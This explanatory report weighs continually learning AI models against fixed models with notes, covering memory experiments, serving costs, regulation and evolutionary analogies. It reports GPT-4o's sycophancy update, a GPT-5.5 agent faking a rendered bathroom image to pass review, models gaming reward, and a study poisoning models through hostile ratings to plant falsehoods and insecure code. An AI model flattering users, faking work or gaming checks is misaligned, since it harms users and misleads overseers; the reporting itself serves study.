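Writing good notes is harder than storing them. The model has to pick out the information that later sessions will need but won't otherwise have. The summaries that annoyed Patel failed to do this. Developers can train this skill directly by grading notes on how well later sessions perform with them, so note-keeping could improve with each generation, like other abilities. Anthropic listed memory among the abilities it had improved when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

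### Repeated tasks at a simulated bank

Tablan and colleagues gave their agents 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with another language model playing the customers. The bank's rules were spread over about 700 policy documents, and a task counted as solved only if the bank's database ended up in the right state. Each agent tried every task four times, always in a new conversation. All the agents, including those without memory, could search the policy documents, so any difference between them came from the notes.

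Without memory, the open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With notes based only on being told whether it had succeeded or failed, it succeeded in 10.3%. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, its success rate rose to 17.0%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with corrections.

First attempts were about as successful with memory as without it, even though by late in the first round the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks. Results improved on the second, third and fourth attempts, so the notes helped when a situation came up again but did little for new ones. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each of the bank's tasks depends on its own rule. An assistant with this sort of memory would remember the joinery firm's fuel rule without becoming a better bookkeeper in general. That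 may be all a customer needs from the notes, if the next generation of models is better in general.

Even on repeated tasks, the notes left many failures uncorrected. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. With memory and corrections, it solved 22 of them at least once but kept failing at the other 62, even though it received a correct solution after each failure. After solving a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, solving 28 of the 57 tasks it had failed without memory and repeating a success 83% of the time. This fits Lambert's expectation that larger systems will make better use of the information they are given, though two models are limited evidence.

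Each condition ran only once. The feedback was also always right, whereas the joinery firm's office manager will sometimes be away, mistaken, or too busy to correct a receipt.

### Notes that go bad

Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 web tasks, such as using an online shop or a map, and on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, such as heating an object and putting it away. Their agents attempted every task five times. The table shows average success over the five rounds for an agent that learns nothing between sessions, StepLearn, and EvoTest, the strongest rival method they tested, which revises the agent's set-up after each session.

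| Tasks and model | No learning | EvoTest | StepLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, GPT-5-mini | 46.5% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Web, Qwen3.5-35B | 25.0% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| Household, GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | 71.3% | 84.0% |
| Household, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.4% | 83.9% | 88.1% |

StepLearn also did better than two methods that trained the Qwen model's weights. The small helper model that wrote the lessons made up only about 5% of the cost of the web runs and 4% of the cost of the household runs. On the web tasks, the agent could also look up examples of its past successes, so the tested rules may not explain all of the improvement there.

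Most of the gain on household tasks came early. With GPT-5-mini, StepLearn succeeded in 85.1% of tasks in the first round and never got above 85.8%. Unlike the bank's tasks, the household tasks resemble one another, so a lesson from one could help with the next before any task was repeated. But the agent then levelled off, whereas Patel's editors kept improving for months. With Qwen, success on web tasks rose more steadily, from 54.8% in the first round to 61.9% in the fifth.

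Other agents got worse with experience. With Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that saves reusable procedures, the success rate fell over the five household rounds from 62.7% to 53.7% using GPT-5-mini, and from 83.6% to 76.1% using Qwen. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the part of StepLearn that retires or demotes unhelpful lessons, household success with GPT-5-mini dropped from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. That was one run, so the size of the drop may be partly chance, but it suggests that a growing collection of notes needs maintenance.

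Shortening the notes is also risky. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which summarising an agent's memory to save space lost 60% of the facts in it and dropped some of the limits on the agent's behaviour without warning. A bookkeeping file, for example, might lose the line "ask if no job is given".

### A lesson applied to the wrong task

Cheng and colleagues studied a different failure, in which the agent uses a correct note in the wrong place. Their agent repaired faulty programs in twelve rounds. The faults were of nine types, such as mistakes at the boundaries of a range or in ordering items. After each round, the agent could propose a new instruction of up to 360 characters, which the system kept if it passed the tests.

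In the first eight runs, the agent shared one instruction across all fault families, and only one new instruction per run passed the tests, a rule about boundaries. The rule raised the score on boundary faults by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it by 0.461 on faults involving missing values and by smaller amounts on three other families. Averaged over the whole run, the agent scored 0.713 with the shared rule and 0.775 with no learning. When Cheng and colleagues supplied the same rule only for boundary faults, the average rose to 0.816.

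The tests did not reveal the problem because the other families had not yet appeared when the rule passed. A developer of an adaptive model has a similar problem when training on one customer's bills worsens the model's answers about another's. The problem is easier to fix with notes, because the software can withhold a rule from a task, while a change to shared weights affects every answer.

The software still has to match each rule to the right task. In a larger set of 27 runs, the agent scored 0.848 when the experimenters supplied the family labels and 0.810 when a trained program predicted them. It scored 0.793 with no learning, so even imperfect sorting helped a little. In another test, the experimenters deliberately gave the agent the wrong rules at the end of the runs. It scored 0.686, against 0.862 with the right rules and 0.764 with only its original instruction.

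Those three figures give a rough break-even point. If the agent always retrieves a rule, and picks the right one with probability *p*, then notes are worth having when

0.862*p* + 0.686(1 − *p*) > 0.764

which works out at *p* > 0.44. With only a few distinct notes this is easy to achieve. It gets harder as the file fills with rules that look alike, such as three van-fuel rules from different years, one of which the owner has since changed. An agent that can decide to use no rule at all would be safer.

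In this experiment, no note improved after the system accepted it. Across the 27 runs, the agent returned 17 times to a family for which it already had a rule, but it never wrote a replacement that passed the tests. All 63 useful rules it accumulated were first drafts. The strictness of the tests may be part of the explanation, since looser tests led to higher average scores, though they also let in some harmful rules.

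GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, gained almost nothing from the notes, scoring 0.914 with them and 0.909 without. The repairs called for ordinary programming knowledge, and the stronger model probably had most of it already. At the bank, where the rules were private, the stronger model gained more percentage points from its notes than the weaker one did. This pattern fits the fixed-model view, which relies on new generations of models for general skill and on notes for what only the customer knows.

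### Passing notes to the next model

For this division of labour to work, notes have to remain useful after the model that wrote them is replaced. Tablan and colleagues tested something close to this by swapping the finished memories of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 6.4% with none and about 24% in its final round with its own. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with notes from Mistral Large, a much weaker model. A new model can therefore benefit from its predecessor's notes, even if the predecessor was far less capable.

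Notes do not always transfer well from one model to the next. MemCollab, an experiment cited by Tablan and colleagues, found that a model can do worse with another model's notes than with none, because the notes record the first model's own shortcuts along with facts about the task. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes guidance that prompts and skills written for older models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, and that users should review them and perhaps remove some. The joinery firm might need ten minutes to review its one-page file. A bank with thousands of rules would have more to check at every release, though it could ask the new model to do much of the checking.

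### Replacement and the Remote Labor Index

The clearest evidence for frequent replacement comes from paid freelance work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures how often an AI agent can complete a real project to a professional standard. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

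When the index came out, in October 2025 according to Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), the best agent, Manus, managed this on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1% according to Clark. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, so a single replacement more than doubled the rate.

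None of these gains required a model to learn while in use. Anthropic keeps the weights behind each model name fixed, and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are separate releases. Scale Labs lists several of the earlier models under dated version names, which suggests that they were fixed too. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety ran the agents in standard programming tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, for up to 24 hours per project. A separate critic agent reviewed the work and sent it back for revision, so an agent could correct its work within a project. The published set-up includes no notes carried from one project to the next. For the 41.3% result, Anthropic's page gives the effort setting but does not describe the agent's memory.

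Better models explain only part of the improvement. The budget per project also rose, from $30 for the first agents to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5 in July. The critic was new too, and the Center for AI Safety found that it improved the results. Customers who buy a replacement get better software along with the new weights, so how much each contributed matters less to them than to researchers.

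The early failures also suggest why replacement helped so much. Scale Labs judged the work amateurish in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete in 35.7%, and some projects failed in several ways. Knowing more about the client wouldn't help a model that delivers only half a video. This supports Greenblatt's point that something other than a lack of learning was holding models back on most tasks in 2025.

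However, the index leaves out the kind of work that Patel complained about. It excludes projects that need direct contact with the client or evaluation over a long period, and the agent starts each of the rest from a complete written brief, as if for a new client. An agent could score 100% and still be no better on its twentieth project for one client than on its first. Businesses buy a great deal of one-off work, so fixed models can win customers there without being able to learn, but the index does not measure how well they would do in a permanent job.

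### Skills that are hard to write down

The view is weakest for tacit skills, such as playing the saxophone. Even there, Mowshowitz was not convinced that written instructions would fail. Someone teaching a language model can give it hundreds of thousands of words at once, build tools for it, and restart it from the same state as many times as necessary. With enough work, he said, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. That would satisfy a customer who only wants to hear the music, but it replaces the skill with a program, and someone has to be able to specify good playing.

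He had a stronger reply to Patel's complaint that models lose his writing style between sessions. He asked why Patel didn't start every session with a set of paragraphs in that style. An example can convey things that its author couldn't state as a rule. If the model picked up Patel's taste from text in one session, the same text should work in the next, provided the software saves the paragraphs themselves and not a summary. So external memory can hold some tacit knowledge. It can't hold a skill that takes hundreds of attempts to learn in this way, because no small set of examples contains it.

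Feedback is also harder to get for such skills. All three memory experiments scored tasks automatically, using a database, a simulator or a set of program tests. The Center for AI Safety tried to build an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and found that it accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when they accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file. An agent that wrote its own lessons from verdicts like these would often record bad work as a success.

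A new generation of models can still improve at a tacit skill that many customers want. The Center for AI Safety found that animations became smoother and matched the voice-over better from one model to the next, without anyone writing down what smooth means. A skill that is both tacit and local, such as knowing which moments of an interview Patel will like, is harder to improve this way. Too few customers share his taste for a developer to train it into the next model, and he can't fully describe it in a file. The fixed-model view's best remedy is saved examples, but none of the three memory experiments tested them on a matter of taste.

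## The view that cost, safety and law hold back models that change after release

A model that learned Patel's taste by changing its weights would not need a file of examples. But its developer would be selling a different model from the one it had tested, and perhaps running a separate version for every customer. Sceptics doubt that a developer can do this cheaply and safely enough to beat a fixed model with notes.

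### Whether safety tests stay valid

Yejin Choi warned at Davos that if a model keeps learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer. Machine learning students are taught early not to mix training with testing, which she called "almost a sin". A model can do well on questions it has practised without having learned anything general, so developers train it, stop, and then test it on fresh material, but a model that keeps learning after release never stops training.

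Developers test the weights θ₀ before release, but after *n* updates customers are using θₙ. If the updates are small, the test result is still some evidence about the new weights, though it gets weaker as updates accumulate. Suppose each nightly update has one chance in a thousand of breaking a given safety behaviour, independently of the other updates. The chance that the behaviour survives a year of updates is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. If a thousand customers each have their own weights, the developer should expect about one new failure every night. The rate is invented, but the losses of safety behaviour on the TRACE benchmark suggest that the real rate isn't zero.

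Notes can also cause trouble. A bookkeeping assistant with the note "pay anything under £500 without an invoice" will behave differently from the assistant the developer tested. But the office manager can read that note and delete it, which returns the assistant to its earlier state. Nobody can read a change in the weights this way, and Bing Liu warns that systems with several parts learning at once can become very hard to control.

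### The cost of separate weights

A language model writes its answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. Providers therefore run many customers' requests together in a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. According to *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), it takes tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to make full use of the chips while a model is writing.

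The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, takes up 140 GB. If requests from 100 customers share a batch, the chips read 140 GB to produce 100 tokens, or 1.4 GB per token. If each customer had a full copy of the model with different weights, the chips would have to read 140 GB for every token, which few customers would pay for.

The usual compromise is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which produces the small added layers of weights that the joinery firm might have. Engineers call such a layer an adapter. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying its input *x* by large grids of weights. LoRA leaves each grid *W* frozen and trains two thin grids, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to the result:

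*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. *B* might have 8,192 rows and 64 columns, and *A* 64 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes about one million weights between them. The adapter then adds only about 1.6% to the arithmetic for *W*.

Memory is a bigger problem. The table shows the total memory needed for 1,000 customers, calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures for model and adapter sizes.

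| What the provider stores | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3 30B A3B |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 140 GB | 60 GB |
| One shared model and 1,000 adapters | 1,190 GB | 6,240 GB |
| 1,000 full copies | 140,000 GB | 60,000 GB |

The Qwen model is less than half the size of the Llama model, but its adapters are almost six times as large. Like many recent models, it is a mixture of experts, which means that much of the network is divided into many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few of them are used for each token. Each expert needs its own adapter weights, so ten customers' adapters together are larger than the model itself.

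Batching does not spread the work of reading an adapter's weights across customers, because only one customer uses each adapter. In the Llama example, when 100 requests use 100 different adapters, the chips read 1.4 GB of shared weights and 1.05 GB of adapter weights per token, 75% more than without adapters. These figures exclude the memory for each session's text, which the provider needs with or without adapters.

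A provider can keep most adapters in cheaper storage and fetch each one when a request needs it, but this makes the customer wait. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters on eight chips. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in the chips' memory, the slowest 5% of requests took hundreds of seconds to return a first token, compared with a target of a quarter of a second. *Scute* (2026) reports a test with 1,024 customers on one graphics card, in which a standard LoRA system met its speed target for only 9% of requests.

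Better engineering can remove much of this cost. *Scute*'s own system met the target for 82% of requests, using other kinds of adapter of only a few megabytes each. Chen and colleagues moved the adapters to a separate server and could then handle, on average, about three times as many requests within their speed limits. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stopped using each customer's adapter partway through an answer and let the shared model finish it. This allowed it to serve up to three times as many requests, with an average relative loss in accuracy of 2.9%.

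The cost of adapters for a service with millions of customers is hard to estimate. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 systems for serving adapters and similar variants. Among the 47 that stated a number, the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only ten systems reported any run with 1,000 or more. Kliukovkin also found no public record of real language-model traffic that shows which adapter each request used. He points out a further cost. Providers save money by storing and reusing the processed form of a long prompt, but they generally cannot reuse it under a different adapter.

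These studies measure the cost of serving adapters that are already trained. An adaptive assistant would also need to train each customer's adapter repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing power to store a lesson that fits in one line of notes.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A developer can avoid most of these serving costs by training one shared model on everybody's feedback. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, and had to withdraw the update within days. GPT-4o stayed fixed between updates, but OpenAI had released five major updates under the same name in the year after the model's launch.

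When OpenAI trains such an update, it grades each answer by combining several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

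Sycophancy here means trying too hard to please the user. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI said this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, especially as many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. The automatic test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

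OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before a conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, though it warned that "our evals won't catch everything", and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good.

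Choi is concerned about tests that go out of date, but OpenAI tested the version it released and still missed the problem, because it wasn't measuring the right thing. So testing an adaptive model again after every update would help only with faults that somebody had thought to test for.

The episode also complicates the idea that competition rewards whatever is good for customers. People who tried the sycophantic version liked it, at least for a few days, and OpenAI had to go against their preference. A model that kept learning from each user's approval could become sycophantic in thousands of separate conversations, with no launch for anyone to block. Other measures of success have similar weaknesses, as Cursor found when its models learned to game their reward. Notes may carry some of the same risk, since OpenAI saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse,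 though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Hostile and careless feedback

ChatGPT's users presumably rated answers honestly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a dishonest user could do only by writing prompts and rating the answers, as an ordinary customer can. They trained open models with seven billion weights on a mixture of normal feedback and feedback from a simulated attacker who rewarded false or unsafe answers.

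After training on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of them from the attacker, the model chose a false statement about an imaginary animal over a true one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. In open-ended programming tasks, the same proportion of bad ratings led it to write code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only for lost abilities would not have noticed the attack.

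Hillel and colleagues found that the number of bad ratings mattered more than their share, so a large company may not be able to rely on millions of honest ratings to offset a few bad ones. When they mixed 100 bad ratings with 10,000 normal ones, the model still picked a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training.

False facts were much harder to plant when the model had to answer in its own words. It usually reverted to what it had learned before, and even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 ratings, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. It seems easier to strengthen a bad habit that a model already has than to teach it a new falsehood. The models were also small, and Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards that commercial developers use. A developer could, for example, limit how much any one account contributes to training.

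Some users reward a model's bad behaviour without meaning to attack it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real chat in which a user got a model to break its safety rules and then praised the answer. A system that treated this praise as a sign of a good answer would learn to break the rules more readily.

Giving each customer separate weights would contain the damage. A dishonest employee of the joinery firm could spoil the firm's own assistant but not a dentist's. But separate weights make an adaptive model expensive to serve, and the developer would have to check a thousand sets for tampering instead of one. Shared learning is cheaper, but it lets strangers influence the answers everyone gets.

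### Lambert's worry about personalised feedback loops

Nathan Lambert thinks continual learning could do harm even if it worked as intended. Transformer compares it with social media, where algorithms already adjust what people see according to how they react. Lambert fears that a fast, personalised feedback loop to a company's own AI system could lead to "all other types of dystopian outcomes". He would be happy to have continual learning if companies' incentives were not misaligned with their users' interests, but as things are going he would prefer that companies did not offer it to the public at all.

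An assistant writes new text to suit each user, whereas a social media feed can only choose among existing posts. If a company earned more the longer people talked to its assistant, an adaptive model could learn what keeps each user talking, even if nobody at the company had decided to exploit a particular weakness.

This is a reason to want adaptive models held back, but it gives little reason to expect that they will be. High serving costs and failed safety tests hurt the company that sells the model, whereas an assistant that people find hard to stop using could make its seller richer. Competition could therefore favour the kind of learning that Lambert fears, unless customers notice and object or a government intervenes.

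### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for AI systems that continue to learn after sale. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The joinery firm's bookkeeping assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the Act deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of the input it later learns from. For instance, a recruitment system might recommend mostly men, then learn from the records of the people hired that men make better candidates. Providers of systems that keep learning must remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and deal with any loops that remain.

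Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale, and must pass it again if the provider later makes a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. So the Act allows learning after sale, but the provider avoids a new assessment only if it can describe the results of that learning beforehand.

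The EU has postponed most of this. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Its final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) leaves the provisions on learning systems unchanged but moves the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay does not cover the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

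The amended Act may also give providers a reason not to change existing systems. High-risk systems already on the market before those dates will generally have to comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The text does not make clear whether gradual learning could count as a significant design change, so a cautious provider might keep its model fixed.

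American regulators have gone further in allowing changes after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the maker of a medical device to apply again before making a significant change to it. In December 2022, Congress allowed makers to get approval for future changes in advance, through what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current guidance on such plans for AI, recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

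A company's plan for software that looks for signs of cancer in photographs of skin might say that the company will retrain the software on pictures from new cameras, test each version on images kept out of training, and release a version only if its accuracy stays above a stated level. The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance explicitly included software that makes such changes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". A change outside the plan can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finishing broader guidance on change plans for all medical devices among the FDA's priorities for 2026.

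Both sets of rules suit narrow software better than a general assistant. The maker of the skin software knows what the software will learn and how to measure it. The maker of an assistant that can learn anything its user teaches it doesn't know this in advance, yet Patel values human employees for that same open-ended learning.

These laws can explain only a little of what happened between 2024 and 2026. The European requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, and they would not cover most office assistants. Developers may have held back in anticipation, but in American medicine, where the rules were already in force, the law provided a way to sell learning systems.

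### Checkpoints, rollback and repeated testing

Developers can avoid many of these dangers by updating a copy of the model instead of the one in service. They can collect corrections during the day, train the copy on them overnight, and then run the safety tests on it. If it passes, they can release it to a small share of users first and go back to the previous checkpoint if anything goes wrong. OpenAI's rollback shows that going back can work even for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. The FDA's change plans apply the same idea in law.

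This answers much of Choi's objection, because customers then use only weights that have passed the tests. It also makes attacks through feedback easier to catch, since the developer can examine the training examples before using them. But this is close to replacing a fixed model every day.

The computing needed for testing grows with the number of sets of weights. If a full round of tests takes an hour of computing, a developer with one shared model needs one hour a night, while a developer with a thousand separate adapters needs a thousand. The second developer could run shorter tests on most adapters, but it would miss more faults, or it could limit how far each adapter may change, which would allow less learning. It was people who noticed that GPT-4o felt wrong, and people can't inspect a thousand assistants every night.

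Testing also takes time. The joinery firm's note about van fuel works on Tuesday morning, but the same lesson built into the model's weights might arrive a week later, after training, tests and a trial on a few users. The firm would need the note in the meantime, and after a week of correct bookkeeping it might not see what the new weights had added.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes good lessons along with bad ones. If the firm's assistant picks up a bad habit in March and nobody notices until May, restoring the February version erases everything useful it has learned since. The developer could save all the corrections and retrain the model on the good ones, but someone would first have to work out which ones caused the bad habit.

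## When a model that learns beats a model that is often replaced

A note can fix a problem like the joinery firm's van fuel entries, so new weights are worth paying for only when notes aren't enough or the next version comes too late. How often that happens depends on what there is to learn and how fast it changes. Biologists have long asked a similar question about when animals benefit from learning what to do rather than being born knowing it.

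### Stephens's result on animal learning

*On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises a conclusion the biologist David Stephens reached in 1991, that learning has an advantage where events change between generations but are regular within one. Stephens argued that change alone does not favour learning, because in a world that changes all the time yesterday's lesson is useless today.

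Suppose the most nourishing berries differ from one generation of birds to the next but stay the same throughout a bird's life. A bird that spends its first weeks trying different berries eats well from then on, while a bird born with its grandparents' tastes eats the wrong ones. If the best berries never changed, the inborn taste would work just as well and spare the bird weeks of trying bad ones. If they changed every day, the bird would learn nothing useful by trying them.

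In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) simulated 1,000 foragers, each with a tiny neural network that guessed the quality of food from a cue such as its colour. Foragers could spend the start of their lives learning, but this gave them less time to eat, and those that ate the most had the most offspring. The cue for the best food changed every 1, 10 or 100 generations. Learning generally evolved readily, but was less likely to when conditions were fairly constant or when foragers' lives were too short to allow much exploring.

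AI models have much shorter generations than animals, relative to the changes they have to adapt to. *How learning can change the course of evolution*, another simulation study, explains that a population can adapt to slow change through natural selection, but when the environment changes faster than the population evolves, individuals have to adapt by learning, and selection improves their ability to learn. A change that is fast for a species of bird may be slow for a company that can release a new model in weeks. If tax rules change once a year and a new version comes out every two months, the rules stay the same for six generations, so the developer can keep up by replacing the model, and the model doesn't need to learn the rules itself.

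### Change over time and differences between customers

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that "change" can mean different things in different models of learning. A foraging animal, for instance, needs to know how good its present patch is and whether the whole habitat is getting better or worse. Eliassen (2009) found that most research had treated only one of these problems at a time. An AI bookkeeping assistant faces a similar pair of problems.

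A new government mileage rate is a change over time. It takes effect for everyone on the same day, so the developer can train it into the next version once for all customers. The more often the developer releases new versions, the shorter the period in which the assistant gets the rate wrong.

The joinery firm's fuel rule is a difference between customers, and it may have stayed the same for ten years. Neither a model released last year nor one released this morning would include it. In Stephens's terms, every new customer is a new environment that then stays fairly regular, which favours learning. Releasing models more often doesn't help, because each version has to serve all the customers at once.

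*Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) found that animals can benefit from learning even if the world is the same for every generation. It is enough that the world contains more situations than an animal can be born prepared for. In the paper's model, an animal has a limited number of memory slots. Each slot can hold either an inborn response, which is always right, or a learned response, which the animal forgets if it doesn't meet the same situation again soon enough. The animal deals with a few situations for a while and then moves on to others.

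This favours learning. If an animal has ten slots in a world of 1,000 equally common situations, and all ten hold inborn responses, it knows what to do 1% of the time. If all ten are instead free for learning, and the animal stays for a long time among the same five situations, it remembers any situation it has met in the last ten steps. The chance that it has met the current one in that time is 1 − (4/5)¹⁰, or about 89%. Learned responses may be worse than inborn ones, but they would have to be far worse to cancel that advantage.

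A language model's weights can store far more than ten rules, but the developer never hears of most firms' rules, and many of them contradict each other. The joinery firm's assistant needs only that firm's rules. This is a good argument for some kind of learning but, like the big world hypothesis, it doesn't favour learning in weights over keeping notes. An assistant also gains nothing by learning a customer's rule if it would have followed it anyway, just as Eliassen says that information is valuable to animals only when it leads to better behaviour.

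### A toy model of the choice

A small calculation shows how the speed of replacement, the quality of notes and the cost of learning trade off against one another. All the numbers are invented, and *s* here means a share of value, not stored material as it did earlier.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Share of a task's value that rests on general knowledge | 0.7 |
| *s* | Share that rests on one customer's ways | 0.3 |
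| *d* | Fraction of the general knowledge that goes stale each month | 0.02 |
| *T* | Months between versions of the fixed model | 6 or 2 |
| *t* | Months between general updates of the adaptive model (its lag) | 0 |
| *r* | Share of the local knowledge that notes supply | 0.3 or 0.7 |
| *k* | Share of the local knowledge that the adaptive model acquires | 0.8 |
| *c* | Extra cost of the adaptive model | 0.10 |

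None of a fixed model's general knowledge is stale on the day of release, and a fraction *dT* is stale on the day of replacement, so on average a fraction *dT*/2 is stale. Its value to a customer is therefore

*F* = *g*(1 − *dT*/2) + *sr*

The adaptive model's general knowledge goes stale only until its next update, and it has its own way of picking up local knowledge, but it costs more:

*A* = *g*(1 − *dt*/2) + *sk* − *c*

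When nearly every assistant on sale is fixed, an adaptive one spreads if *A* is greater than *F*. Biologists call this an invasion condition, meaning the condition under which a rare type does better than the common one. Here it works out as

*g* · *d* · (*T* − *t*)/2 + *s* · (*k* − *r*) > *c*

The first term is the advantage of fresher general knowledge, and the second is the advantage of knowing the customer better. Their sum must exceed the extra cost of 0.10.

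| Months between versions | Share supplied by notes | First term | Second term | Sum | Does the adaptive model spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.042 | 0.150 | 0.192 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.164 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.072 | No |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.044 | No |

In this example, better notes matter more than faster releases. If the notes are poor, the adaptive model spreads even when the developer replaces the fixed model every day, because the second term alone is 0.150. The adaptive model does not spread if the notes are good, even when the developer replaces the fixed model only twice a year. With a new version every two months, the notes need to supply just over half of the local knowledge to stop the adaptive model from spreading.

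The answer depends on these numbers. In a field where more than about 8.6% of general knowledge went stale each month, replacing the fixed model every two months instead of every six would help it more than improving its notes from 0.3 to 0.7. The cost *c* matters at least as much. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes retraining a language model after every session as prohibitively expensive, which would make *c* too large for the adaptive model to spread in any row of the table. If better engineering brought *c* down to 0.04, the adaptive model would spread in all four cases.

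The share *r* also varies. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments where conditions changed partway through a series of tasks. Agents that kept a record of their experience improved from task to task, did worse when conditions changed, and then recovered. Notes that were right can become wrong, so a firm that often changes its own rules would have a lower *r*. It would probably have a lower *k* too, since an adaptive model would also have to unlearn the old rules.

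### How fast the better type spreads

The invasion condition says whether the adaptive model spreads, but not how quickly. Biologists often use the replicator equation for this. It assumes that a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how well it does compared with the average. If *p* is the adaptive model's share of customers, then its share after one round of buying is

*p*′ = *pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

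When versions are six months apart and notes are poor, *A* is 0.84 and *F* is 0.748. If the adaptive model starts with 1% of customers, the average value is 0.01 × 0.84 + 0.99 × 0.748, or about 0.749. The adaptive model's share then rises to 0.0084/0.749, or about 1.12%.

Each round multiplies the ratio of adaptive to fixed models by 0.84/0.748, or about 1.123. Adaptive models reach half the market when this ratio has risen from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes about 40 rounds. Growth looks slow for most of that time, and after 20 rounds adaptive models have only about 9% of the market.

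Forty rounds take a little over three years if customers choose again every month, but 40 years if they sign annual contracts. Three years of annual contracts would raise the adaptive model's market share from 1% to 1.4%, a change that a market survey could easily miss. A small share at the end of 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that customers don't value learning.

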